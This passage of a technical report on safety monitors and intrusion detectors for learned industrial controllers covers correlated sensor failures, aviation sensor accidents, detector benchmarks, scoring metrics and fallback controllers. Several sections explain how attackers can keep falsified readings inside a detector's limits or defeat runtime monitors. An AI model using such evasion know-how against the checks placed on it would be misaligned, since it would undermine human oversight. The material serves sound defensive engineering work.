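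An engineer can measure the quantities in the sensitivity formula before relying on a shadow model. Adding 1 mm to the gauge readings in recorded data and rerunning both models gives s₁ and s₂ without a test on the plant itself. The differences between the two models' outputs on the unaltered recordings give the normal spread. The engineer should repeat these measurements for each operating state, because a learned controller that responds strongly to the gauge while the tank is filling may barely respond to it when the level is steady.

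## When independent checks fail together

A second check is useful if it catches false readings that the first one misses. Testing each check separately cannot show whether it does, because two checks that each perform very well may still miss the same readings. A single cause, such as a power cut or a maintenance mistake, may also disable both checks, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

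### The chance that both checks miss

Suppose each of two checks misses a share p of false readings. Their misses are independent if the second check still misses only a share p of the readings that got past the first. The chance that both miss is then p × p. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the chance is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The second term is the covariance of the two misses, since p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no result with probability p.

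| Correlation ρ | Both miss, if each misses 5% | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches | Both miss, if each misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% | 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 85.5% | 101 in a million |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 47.5% | 500 in a million |
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 1,000 in a million |

Small correlations matter most for very reliable checks. Compared with independent misses, a correlation of 0.1 roughly triples the chance that two checks both miss a bad reading if each misses 5% of them, but multiplies that chance by about 100 if each misses only 0.1%.

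Two checks' misses can be correlated even if the checks share no parts, data or designers, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose each check misses 1% of easy attacks, which make up 90% of attacks, and 41% of hard ones. Each check then misses 5% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both checks miss 1.7% of all attacks, nearly seven times the 0.25% in the table, and the correlation between their misses is about 0.3.

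Physical separation, different suppliers and different model architectures each remove some shared causes of failure but leave others, though engineers often take them as signs of independence. Two gauges on opposite sides of a tank may use the same power supply. Gauges from two suppliers may contain the same pressure element. Two neural networks with different architectures may have been trained on the same log, including hours when the gauge was frozen.

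### The accident near Perpignan

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany crashed into the sea near Perpignan, in southern France, killing all seven people on board. The flight was to check the aircraft's systems before it went back to its owner, Air New Zealand, according to *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency.

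The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, each with a small vane that turns with the airflow to measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If this angle gets too large, the wings stall and lose lift, so the flight computers normally stop the pilots from raising it that far. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the sensors belonged to separate air data systems, one for the captain's instruments, one for the copilot's and one for the standby instruments. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), an account of the BEA investigation, adds that the two sensors that failed were on opposite sides of the fuselage.

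Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors, and water got into sensors 1 and 2. The vanes had heaters, but the insides of the sensor bodies did not. At about 32,000 feet, the water froze and jammed both vanes within about two minutes. According to extracts from BEA's final report in Albright (2016), the readings stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which are normal values for level cruise. The aircraft's monitoring system did not warn the crew.

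About 40 minutes later, the crew slowed down to demonstrate the stall protection at about 3,000 feet, although Airbus's manual for such flights calls for about 14,000. The stuck sensors still indicated the cruise angle, so the protection never came on. The minimum speeds on the pilots' displays were also wrong. They fell in proportion to the airspeed, so the aircraft would never have seemed to reach them.

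Sensor 3 was still working and set off the stall warning at 99 knots. The crew then lost control, and the recordings stopped 62 seconds after that first warning. BEA blamed the improvised check as well as the frozen sensors, and the crew never corrected a stabiliser that had moved fully nose-up.

Another check did detect the inconsistency by comparing two estimates of the aircraft's weight, one from the angle of attack and the other from the takeoff weight minus the fuel burned. When the estimates no longer matched, a cockpit display showed a message to check the weight, but the crew did not notice it. A repeated-value test on each sensor might also have worked, because neither vane moved during the climb to 39,000 feet or the descent.

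### What a majority vote assumes

With three sensors, a common rule is to discard the reading that disagrees with the other two. Pen Test Partners, a security company, describes such a vote on the A321, a longer version of the A320. The rule works if at most one sensor is wrong, or if two are wrong by different amounts. Two random faults seldom give matching readings, but two sensors that freeze during steady flight do, because each holds roughly the value that was correct when it froze. When the true angle later changes, the frozen sensors still agree with each other, so the rule discards the working one.

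This seems to have happened on a Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao in November 2014 (AeroInside, *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014*). Angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 froze at too high an angle, so the stall protection pushed the nose down and the aircraft lost 4,000 feet. Maintenance staff on the ground first suggested switching off air data unit 3, which had no effect, and later worked out that sensors 1 and 2 were probably frozen. When the crew switched off unit 2, they no longer had to pull the nose up, and the aircraft landed safely.

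A shared cause of faults can make a vote among sensors much less reliable. Suppose each of three sensors is wrong 0.1% of the time. If their faults are independent, two or more are wrong at once about three times in a million. If a tenth of each sensor's faults come from a cause that affects all three, this rises to about 102 times in a million. Replacing the sensors with better ones helps little unless it also removes the shared cause.

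### Separately written programs

Programs written separately can still fail in the same way. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

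Knight and Leveson ran every program on the same million inputs. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 130 times expected if the failures had been independent. The difference arose partly because different programmers made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

Voting still helped. In a group of three programs chosen at random, at least two failed on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one. The experiment used students and a single small specification, so these ratios may not apply elsewhere, but it showed that programs written separately do not necessarily fail independently.

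Learned models can also make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture made more similar errors, but the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. The 60% figure covers only cases where both models were wrong, so it is not a value of ρ and is weak evidence of how often two water-level predictors would fail together.

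### Eight detectors on the same attacks

Closer evidence comes from SWaT. *One IDS is not Enough! Exploring Ensemble Learning for Industrial Intrusion Detection* (Wolsing, Kus and colleagues, 2023) ran eight detectors on its 36 attacks. Four were the Invariant, PASAD, TABOR and Seq2SeqNN detectors from the GeCo comparison. The other four were simple checks for values out of range, steep changes, frozen values and unusual histograms.

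Of the eight detectors, Invariant caught the most attacks, 30, and the histogram check caught the fewest, 13. If their misses had been independent, the expected number of attacks missed by all eight would have been 0.02, but all eight missed the same three. The detectors use very different methods, but they all examine the same recorded process data, and some attacks barely disturb it.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Attacks detected | False alarms |
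|---|---|---|
| Invariant alone | 30 | 217 |
| Any detector | 33 | 160 |
| At least two | 30 | 68 |
| At least three | 26 | 60 |
| Majority (at least four) | 17 | 34 |
| At least five | 14 | 16 |
| All eight | 4 | 0 |

Requiring two detectors to agree caught as many attacks as Invariant alone, with fewer than a third of the false alarms. The "any detector" rule also produced fewer false alarms than Invariant, probably because neighbouring alarms merged into longer ones. Stricter rules caught far fewer attacks, partly because detectors missed the same ones. Detectors also often raised alarms at different moments of the same attack, and the rules counted only simultaneous alarms.

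To correct for this timing problem, Wolsing and colleagues extended the alarms of two detectors by a minute and discarded very short alarms from two others. The rule requiring three detectors then caught 25 attacks and cut false alarms from 60 to 7. However, they chose these adjustments after examining the alarms on SWaT, so the improvement may be smaller on a new plant.

### A better controller can weaken its monitor

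The share of dangerous situations a monitor catches also depends on which ones the controller creates. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested this in a driving simulator in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). A neural network drove a car, and a separate monitor braked if it detected an imminent collision. The monitor had its own laser-based distance sensor and used no machine learning, in line with the usual advice to keep checks separate.

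The team saved five versions of the controller during training and tested each on 2,400 simulated trips. They first let the controller drive until it crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the trip with the monitor allowed to brake in the last two seconds before the crash. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes it prevented, so

crashes per km with the monitor = crashes per km without it × (1 − coverage)

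In the easiest traffic, coverage was 76% with the first version of the controller and 57% with the last. The table shows the results with twice as many other vehicles.

| Controller version | Crashes per km, no monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

Version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. Training had taught the controller to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, so the monitor could prevent a smaller share of those that remained. An engineer who assumed that the monitor's coverage had not changed since version 2 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per km for version 5 across all four traffic conditions, but the actual average was 0.174.

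Terrosi and colleagues stress that the simulated car was immature and unrealistically dangerous, and that their numbers do not apply to real vehicles. The setup also did not allow the monitor's false alarms to cause accidents. But the experiment shows that the effect can occur, and something similar could happen with false sensor readings. If engineers train a controller to cope with obvious sensor faults such as sudden jumps, most of the remaining harmful faults will be subtle ones that a monitor may also miss. Engineers therefore need to test the controller and monitor together after each retraining.

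### How many false sensors a plant can tolerate

A plant's state is the set of quantities that determine how it will behave next, such as a tank's level and the rate at which it is filling. The plant is observable if its sensor readings over time are enough to work out this state. If up to s unknown sensors may give false readings, a monitor can recover the state only if the plant remains observable after removing any 2s sensors. This condition, called 2s-sparse observability, is also sufficient for a linear system without noise.

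Suppose a tank has two level gauges and ten flow meters, and the flow is steady but unknown. One gauge reads 600 mm and the other 660 mm, and both rise at the rate the flow meters report. Either gauge could be false, and the flow meters can't show which, because they measure how fast the level changes, not where it started. With s = 1, the test removes any two sensors. Removing both gauges leaves no way to find the level, so the tank cannot tolerate even one false sensor, though it has twelve.

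Adding a third gauge would help, although adding another hundred flow meters would not. If two gauges read 600 mm and the third reads 660 mm, and at most one sensor is giving a false reading, the level must be 600 mm. Tolerating two false sensors requires five gauges.

The number of sensors to remove is 2s because the monitor has to choose between two explanations, each with a different set of up to s sensors giving false readings. If the readings from the sensors outside both sets fit both explanations, the monitor has no basis for choosing.

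In October 2026, *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* applied this condition to learned controllers in mobile radio networks. In its example, a learned controller shifts load between cells in a simulated ring of six radio cells. A monitor is meant to hand control to a fallback controller if a cell approaches overload. The monitor has six readings based on reports from phones, which an attacker with phones in the cells could influence. It also has counters inside the base stations, which the paper assumes no attacker can falsify. The table shows how many false readings the monitor can tolerate.

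| Counters | If any reading could be false | If only phone-based readings could be false |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

Adding a third counter raises the last column from one to six because three counters are enough to determine the load in every cell, so the monitor can ignore all six phone-based readings. With only two counters, the monitor still depends on phone-based readings that may be false. It tolerated two false readings when the two counters were in neighbouring cells, but only one when they were as far apart as possible. According to the paper, a different network could reverse this result.

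A monitor can sometimes tolerate more false readings if it has less to determine. With two counters, the limit rises from one false reading to two if the monitor only has to determine whether one particular cell is overloaded, and to three if it only has to determine the total load. But the limit stays at one if the monitor has to check three alternating cells.

If the condition fails, a cautious monitor can still protect the network by switching to the fallback whenever any state consistent with the readings would be unsafe. But the attacker can then trigger the fallback at will, so the learned controller may hardly ever run.

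The condition can give the wrong limit when engineers apply it to a model fitted from data. In the radio example, a model with an error of about 0.14% gave a limit of three false readings, when the true limit was one. The error made some changes in load appear barely visible in the remaining readings when they were actually invisible. Counting a change as visible only if it affects the readings by more than a set margin restored the correct limit. The paper's tests all use simplified linear models rather than a working network, and the limits in the table come from a single six-cell ring.

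The condition also depends on choosing s correctly. Three angle-of-attack sensors can tolerate one false reading, but at Perpignan a single rinse with water blocked two of them, so s should have been two and three sensors were too few. An engineer choosing s should therefore ask how many sensors a single cause could affect.

### Choosing a second check

A less accurate second check can be the better choice if its misses depend less on the first check's. Suppose the first check misses 5% of false readings. If the second also misses 5%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, 2.6% go undetected. If it misses 20% but its misses are independent of the first's, 1% go undetected. So a crude water balance may be a better addition to a neural predictor than another neural predictor.

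The most useful second check often relies on different physics from the first. The weight comparison at Perpignan partly did, because fuel burned does not depend on the angle of attack. In the tank, a blocked inlet that corrupts a pressure gauge's reading would not affect a sensor that weighs the water.

If the second sensor has a separate data path, with its own wiring, power supply and clock, a fault in the historian or the network cannot falsify both readings. But the two sensors may still share maintenance. At Buncefield, the tank gauge and the independent switch worked differently and failed for different reasons, yet the same contractor serviced both.

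A learned check's independence depends on its training data as well as its design. A shadow model that uses different sensors avoids the weak sensitivity that comes from sharing a gauge, but it may still have learned that gauge's errors if the gauge supplied its training targets. An engineer can instead train the model on data from just after a calibration, or use a physical equation that needs no training. Data from a different period helps only if the fault was absent then.

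Measuring how often two checks miss the same attack takes many more tests than measuring each check's own miss rate. If each check misses 5% of attacks, 36 attacks would produce an average of about 0.09 joint misses if the misses are independent and 0.95 if they have a correlation of 0.5. Even with that correlation, there is a 38% chance of seeing no joint misses. With 1,000 false readings injected into recorded data, the expected numbers are 2.5 and 26, which are much easier to tell apart. The false readings should vary in type, size and timing, since a thousand copies of one fault would reveal little about how the checks handle other faults.

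Injected faults also cover only the causes that somebody has thought of. The engineer should therefore list everything the two checks share, including software libraries, calibration equipment, cleaning procedures and the people who carry them out.

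## How detection performance is measured

A detector can score well or badly on the same attack, depending on the rule for what counts as a miss. Suppose an attacker falsifies a tank's level reading for ten minutes, and the detector flags only one of the 600 false readings, in the ninth minute. The detector caught the attack if the rule counts attacks, but missed 599 readings if it counts readings. A third rule could require a warning in time to act, and if the operator needed five minutes to prevent an overflow, this one came too late.

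### Scoring readings and scoring attacks

The most common scores treat every reading as a separate test. Let TP be the number of attacked readings that the detector flags, FN the number of attacked readings it passes, and FP the number of normal readings it flags. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Many papers also report accuracy, the share of all readings the detector classifies correctly. It is a poor measure when attacks are rare. *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026) reports that 12.1% of the 449,920 rows in the labelled SWaT data were recorded during attacks. A detector that never raised an alarm would be about 88% accurate on this data.

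Some researchers apply point adjustment before calculating precision and recall. If the detector flags any reading during an attack, this method counts every reading in that attack as flagged. The reasoning is that one alarm is enough to alert an operator, but random guessing can also score well. Suppose ten-minute attacks cover 12% of a recording with one reading a second. A detector that flags 1% of readings at random has a 99.8% chance of flagging at least one reading in any given attack. Its F1 score is 0.02 without point adjustment and 0.96 with it.

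Time-aware scores treat each attack and each alarm as a time interval. In the simplest version, recall is the share of attacks that overlap an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that overlap an attack. Detection delay is a separate score.

These scores can rank the same two detectors in opposite orders. For example, a series of 100 readings, one per second, might contain attacks at seconds 11–40, 61–65 and 81–85. Detector A raises one alarm, at seconds 21–40. Detector B raises four two-second alarms, at seconds 12–13, 62–63, 82–83 and 95–96, the last of which is false.

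| Score | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, by reading | 100% | 75% |
| Recall, by reading | 50% | 15% |
| F1, by reading | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| F1 after point adjustment | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| F1, by interval | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Attacks detected within 5 seconds | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Detector A has the higher F1 score when each reading is counted separately, because 30 of the 40 attacked readings come from the first attack. Detector B has the higher F1 score under the other counting methods and is faster, though an operator whose plant shuts down at every alarm might still prefer A.

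Interval scores can also reward a detector that never stops alarming. A single alarm from the first reading to the last overlaps every attack, has no delay, and produces no separate false alarm, so the detector's F1 by interval is 1, the maximum. *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Wolsing, 2026) uses a more careful pair of scores, enhanced time-aware precision (eTaP) and enhanced time-aware recall (eTaR). eTaR gives every attack the same weight, however long it lasts, and eTaP gives diminishing credit for long alarms. eTaF1 combines the two.

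### One long attack on SWaT

The same reversal happens with real detectors. On SWaT, Wolsing reports an F1 score, calculated over individual readings, of 77.9% for TABOR, which uses timed state machines, and 17.5% for the neural predictor Seq2SeqNN. Under eTaF1, Seq2SeqNN scores 44.9% and TABOR 27.3%. Seq2SeqNN detected 27 of the 36 attacks and TABOR detected 20, but Seq2SeqNN missed an attack that lasted about nine and a half hours and accounts for 63% of all attacked readings.

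Neither score measures when an operator would have heard the alarm. TABOR's alarms closely match the attacks in the log, but TABOR assigns them retrospectively, after dividing the signal into segments, so they would come later in a live plant.

Papers also differ in how they treat the time just after an attack, when the plant is still recovering. Wolsing does not count an alarm as false if it falls within 60 seconds of an attack. The original paper on Seq2SeqNN counted an attack as detected even if the alarm came 15 minutes after the attack ended, and another team ignored the hour after each attack. Differences between these papers' headline figures therefore partly reflect these scoring rules.

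Few researchers had adopted better scores by 2021, the last year that Wolsing's survey of 609 papers covers. Scores computed per reading made up 89.8% of the metrics in those papers. Only 48 papers reported a detection delay, 16 used the newer time-aware scores, and 157 gave no numerical score. The dissertation recommends reporting several metrics together with a plot of the alarms over time.

### Four simple tests against the neural networks

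Most detectors in this field are complicated, and for years nobody checked whether they had to be. In *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022) reviewed papers citing three common datasets and found 70 with detectors that learn from normal data. Neural networks made up 63% of these detectors, and 23% of the papers used detectors that required graphics processors. The typical detector was tested on only one or two datasets. Some papers added a basic range check to a larger system, but the team found none that tested such a check alone.

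They then built four detectors that are about as simple as a detector can be. Each one learns the lowest and highest value of some property in normal data, separately for every sensor and actuator. To allow for noise and for normal behaviour missing from the training data, it widens that range by half its width at each end:

lower limit = min − (max − min)/2

upper limit = max + (max − min)/2

This doubles the learned range. The table shows the rule with illustrative numbers.

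| Test | Property | Range in training | Alarm outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinMax | Value of the reading | 500 to 800 mm | 350 to 950 mm |
| Gradient | Change per second | −2 to +2 mm | −4 to +4 mm |
| Steadytime | Time a valve stays in one position | 10 to 30 minutes | 0 to 40 minutes |
| Histogram | Readings with the valve open, per 1,000 | 200 to 400 | 100 to 500 |

The doubling needs no tuning, but it lowers the bottom limit to zero whenever the longest time in training is at least three times the shortest, as in the third row. The test can then no longer flag a valve that moves too soon.

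The combined detector, also called SIMPLE, raises an alarm if any of the four tests raises one. The team compared it with three complex detectors on SWaT, WADI, HAI and a second water-distribution testbed, WDT. Each table cell gives the share of attacks detected, then the number of separate false alarms.

| Detector | SWaT | WADI | WDT | HAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 75%, 23 | 64%, 9 | 22%, 3 | 86%, 26 |
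| Seq2SeqNN | 72%, 37 | 57%, 6 | 4%, 3 | 4%, 5 |
| TABOR | 67%, not given | 29%, 0 | 18%, 0 | 70%, 7 |
| PASAD | 44%, 14 | 14%, 3 | 12%, 2 | 4%, 11 |

SIMPLE detected the largest share of attacks on every dataset. All the detectors did badly on WDT, partly because some of its attacks, such as network scans, don't affect the physical process. TABOR's 70% on HAI illustrates the loophole in interval scores, since it had only seven false alarms but spent about 75 hours in alarm outside the attacks.

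The team also collected published SWaT results for twelve complex detectors. These caught 25 of the 36 attacks on average, and the two best caught 32. SIMPLE caught 27, but with so few attacks, its lead of two over the average is not meaningful. Even if the 36 were a random sample of all possible attacks, 27 detections would be compatible with a true detection rate from about 59% to 86%.

Choosing a test by its per-reading F1 score would have ruled out the Gradient test, even though it caught 25 attacks, the most of the four tests. For 21 of those attacks, it also pointed to the sensor or actuator that the attacker had targeted. Its F1 score was 0.01 because it fires only when a value jumps, so it flags almost none of the readings between jumps.

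The SWaT comparison left out seven of the 51 sensors and actuators because their behaviour in the test data no longer matched the training data. Other researchers do the same, but this step would be hard to repeat in a working plant because an operator installing a detector can't know in advance which signals will change.

### What easy attacks prove

Simple tests do well on these datasets partly because many of the attacks are easy to see. Wolsing and colleagues plotted some of the attacks in SWaT, which include levels far outside the normal range, sudden jumps, and a valve that stays in one position for far too long. They point out that real attacks can be just as obvious, citing an intruder in Florida who raised a water plant's sodium hydroxide setting about a hundredfold. But they leave open whether simple tests are enough in general or only for these datasets.

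All four tests would have missed the frozen gauge at Buncefield. The flat line in the plot is from a valve, and the Steadytime and Histogram tests apply only to signals with at most ten distinct values in training, because a noisy reading has no obvious steady state. A level gauge with a resolution of 0.1 mm takes thousands of values, so neither test covers it. The other two tests check the value's range and its change per second. A gauge that freezes at its current reading passes both, because the value is within range and a change of zero is normal for a steady tank.

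When an attacker freezes a reading, it often jumps from the true value to the false one at the start, and the Gradient test can catch that jump. Detecting many attacks with flat readings therefore doesn't show that a detector can find a gauge that has stuck without a jump. Replayed readings would also stay within all four ranges, except perhaps where they join the real ones.

### Moving a detector to another plant

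A plant operator needs a detector that works outside its author's testbed. Wolsing reimplemented four complex detectors in a common software framework and trained each from scratch on four datasets, with BATADAL in place of WDT. The original evaluation of each detector used at least part of SWaT. The table lists their eTaF1 scores beside those of SIMPLE.

| Detector | SWaT | WADI | HAI | BATADAL |
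|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 52.3% | 54.4% | 71.7% | 45.7% |
| Invariant | 41.1% | 48.1% | 38.3% | 29.3% |
| Seq2SeqNN | 44.9% | 37.1% | 4.2% | 11.0% |
| TABOR | 27.3% | 13.9% | 0% | 24.1% |
| PASAD | 7.5% | 4.8% | 1.3% | 14.1% |

Seq2SeqNN did reasonably well on WADI, which resembles SWaT, but its performance dropped sharply on HAI, where the data is noisier and parts of the process have no clear repeating pattern. The methods can run and learn something on a new plant, but a good score on one plant is weak evidence of a good score on another. The dissertation's author also designed SIMPLE and tuned the rival detectors with what he calls reasonable effort, so their inventors might have got better results from them.

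Some detectors' scores depend heavily on tuning. When Wolsing trained TABOR repeatedly on SWaT with different settings, its F1 score, calculated per reading, ranged from 0.07 to 0.79, with a median of 0.15. Published scores usually come from near the top of such a range. Finding the settings that produce such a score requires recorded attacks, which an operator may not have.

MinMax was far less sensitive. Its F1 score on SWaT hardly changed for margins between about 0.6 and 5 times the default, but I would not read much into that stability.

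On SWaT, F1 computed over individual readings depends mostly on one very long attack, so the result may show only that this attack pushed some value far outside its normal range.

Detectors that learn from examples of attacks can need thousands of them. In *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on network traffic from a laboratory gas pipeline. Its recall was 0.987 with all 48,049 attack samples in the training set, but only about 0.44 with 5,000. Three samples were enough for it to detect an attack that used an otherwise unused command code, but recall for an attack that altered sensor readings kept rising as the team added more. A working plant is unlikely to have thousands of labelled examples of its own falsified readings.

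### Turning readings into labels

Some detectors cannot use a level of 612.3 mm directly and need a label such as "normal" or "high". In *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of dividing readings into labels while building a single model of a plant's network traffic and physical process. The best method depended on the metric. Dividing by quantiles, which puts equal numbers of readings in each group, gave an accuracy of 0.77 and a precision of 0.71, but a recall that rounds to zero.

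Replacing sensor readings with labels for ranges of values can hide an attack. Suppose a tank's level ranges from 500 to 800 mm but spends 90% of its time spread evenly between 590 and 610 mm, with the rest split equally above and below. With ten quantile groups, the top group runs from about 609 to 800 mm, so a false jump from 615 to 790 mm would leave the label unchanged. Ten groups of equal width would reveal that jump but miss a drift from 592 to 618 mm, which stays inside one group.

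Lenz and colleagues also tried a large language model as a detector, hoping to avoid manual settings altogether. Monitoring all of SWaT at once needed more than the 96 GB of graphics memory on their computing node. When they ran the model on one subprocess at a time, it raised alarms almost constantly, except on the fifth, where the readings vary little. Its output also included no usable explanation for an alarm. This small exploratory experiment is weak evidence about what other models or set-ups could do. *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* describes a system that calls a language model only when simple rules are inconclusive, but its tests cover four attack scenarios rather than the full SWaT recording.

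### When real failures are rare

Even a very low false alarm rate produces many false alarms if the monitor runs enough tests. Suppose a plant tests 500 sensors every minute, and each test has a false alarm probability of 0.00001. The number of false alarms a day is

500 × 1,440 × 0.00001 = 7.2

A monitor that averages 7.2 false alarms a day raises 216 in a 30-day month. If one sensor fails each month and the monitor catches it with one alarm, only one of the month's 217 alarms is real.

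The monitor in the example already catches every failure, so improving detection would barely change this. Cutting the false alarm probability to one in ten million would leave about two false alarms a month, and roughly one alarm in three would be real.

Another option is to wait for two alarms in a row from the same sensor. This delays every real alarm by a minute. False alarms are rarely independent, since the same ripple or changed setpoint can last for several minutes. If a false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another in the next minute, the rule still leaves 3.6 false alarms a day, compared with one in about 38 years if they were independent.

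This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain so many attacks. On SWaT, 26 of SIMPLE's 49 alarms (53%) were real. The other 23 were false, which is about five a day over the roughly 4.6 days of labelled data without attacks. At that rate, a plant with one real attack a month would have about 150 false alarms for each real one. The true figure might be somewhat lower, because some of the 23 false alarms came while the plant was recovering from an attack.

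All the false alarm counts in these comparisons come from testbeds or simulations, so they are a poor guide to how often false alarms would occur in a working plant. On-line monitoring at Sizewell B produced figures from a working plant, but these are counts of transmitters wrongly flagged for calibration, not of alarms per day. Wolsing and colleagues report that industrial detectors are rarely deployed and tend to perform worse in deployment than in the laboratory.

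An operator can measure a detector's false alarm rate directly by running it with its alarms disconnected from the controls, but this can take months. If false alarms occur independently at an average of one a month, there is still a 5% chance of seeing none in three months. An operator therefore needs at least about three months without a false alarm as evidence that the rate is below one a month.

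### What a testbed leaves out

Short recordings miss rare operating modes. If a plant carries out a procedure one day a year, a seven-day recording has about a 2% chance of including it. A detector trained on that recording may raise a false alarm the first time the procedure happens, and its benchmark score would not reflect this.

The surroundings can change too. Lenz and colleagues simulated a plant whose data packets arrived every 46 milliseconds on average over a wired link, with a standard deviation of 0.37 milliseconds. Over a disturbed wireless link, the average barely changed, but the standard deviation rose to 1.47 milliseconds. If these intervals are normally distributed, an alarm limit of three standard deviations, set on the wired link, would flag about 45% of healthy packets on the wireless one.

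Sensor ageing is too slow to appear in SWaT's 11 days of data. A gauge that drifts by 1 mm a month is wrong by 36 mm after three years, but it moves less than 0.4 mm in 11 days, which is less than the noise in the example tank.

Finally, recorded attacks cannot adapt to the detector being tested. The SWaT team carried out its attacks in 2015, before most of these detectors existed. A real attacker who learned that a plant used MinMax would keep the false values inside MinMax's limits. Testing a detector against such an attacker means giving the attacker the detector and its threshold, as Urbina and colleagues did.

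## What the controller does after an alarm

Detecting a false reading protects a plant only if the controller then switches to a safer action. Which action is safer depends on how long the plant can wait and which other information is still reliable.

### Why a learned controller keeps filling

A learned controller's behaviour comes from its training data, which may contain no frozen readings. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which gives advice on using AI in the computer systems that run physical equipment. It lists safety-related edge cases among the data that industrial sites find hard to capture.

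The effect of this gap depends on what the controller receives. If it gets only the latest level, it can't tell a frozen reading of 55% from a live one, and it does what it learned to do at that level. If it also gets the last few minutes of readings and valve positions, it may face a combination that never occurred in training, such as an open inlet and a flat level, and its output could be almost anything. Adding simulated freezes to the training data helps only if the controller has another input, such as a flow meter reading, that distinguishes a frozen gauge from a steady tank.

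Feedback then drives the plant to correct an error that does not exist. Suppose a tank's gauge freezes at 55% when the target is 60%. Each minute, 3% of the tank's capacity flows in and 2% flows out, so the true level rises by 1% of capacity, or one point, a minute. After five minutes the tank reaches its target, but the reading is still five points short and the controller leaves the inlet open. The tank overflows after

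(100 − 55) / 1 = 45 minutes

Those 45 minutes have to cover detection, decision and valve closure. If the monitor takes 15 minutes to raise an alarm, an operator takes 10 to confirm it and the valve takes 2 to close, the level peaks at just over 80%. If the operator takes 30 minutes instead, the tank is full just as the valve starts to close.

The tank may also overflow sooner than this. Many controllers respond to accumulated error, so they open the inlet further the longer the reading stays below the target. If the net filling rate grows by 0.05 points a minute every minute, the tank overflows after 27 minutes. If the gauge freezes at 90% and the target is 95%, the tank overflows in ten minutes even at the original rate. Engineers should calculate the time limit from the highest level and fastest filling the plant allows.

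### Six responses and what each assumes

| Response | What it assumes | How it can fail in the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | The level will barely change before good readings return | The controller keeps acting on 55% |
| Substitute a prediction | The model and its other inputs are right | Small flow errors add up |
| Drop the sensor | The alarm identified the right sensor, and the others are enough | No other sensor measures the level |
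| Switch to a fallback controller | The fallback has a true reading and enough time | It reads the same frozen gauge |
| Shut down | Stopping is safe | The outlet empties the tank |
| Ask a person | Somebody has time and separate evidence | The operator's screen also shows 55% |

Holding the last value works for a lost network packet but not for a frozen gauge, because the held value is the frozen one. Holding also repeats the same reading, which can trigger a repeated-value test further along the data path unless the software marks held values. The hold needs a short time limit. If the inlet can supply 5% of the tank's capacity a minute and the outlet is shut, a 12-second hold can hide a rise of one percentage point in the tank's level.

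A prediction has to start from a reading taken before the fault. If the gauge froze 15 minutes before the alarm, a prediction that starts from the latest reading is 15 points too low. The monitor therefore needs a stored record of the flows, so that it can recalculate the level from the last time the gauge moved. Flow-meter errors accumulate from that point. Suppose the controller holds the predicted level steady with both flows reading 2% a minute, but the inflow meter reads 1% too low and the outflow meter 1% too high. The true level then rises by about 2.4 points an hour, and a tank at 60% overflows in about 17 hours, which is usually enough time to repair a gauge.

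Dropping a sensor is difficult for a learned controller because a neural network normally expects a fixed set of inputs. Replacing the missing level reading with zero would make the tank look empty. Engineers can instead train the controller on examples with missing inputs, or give it an estimate that separate software calculates from the remaining sensors. Either way, those sensors must provide enough information to determine the level.

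Shutting down is not always safe, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. Closing a tank's inlet prevents an overflow, but if the outlet keeps drawing 2% of its capacity a minute, a tank at 70% will be empty in 35 minutes.

A person can use evidence the controller lacks if they know what to check. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sources, including vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. It also warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need to run equipment manually.

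### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is the standard way to switch to a fallback. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* traces it to work by Seto and Sha. It has three parts: a learned controller that nobody has verified, a fallback simple enough to verify, and a monitor that chooses between them. For the tank, it works as follows:

1. The engineer defines the safe range, which is any level below 100%.
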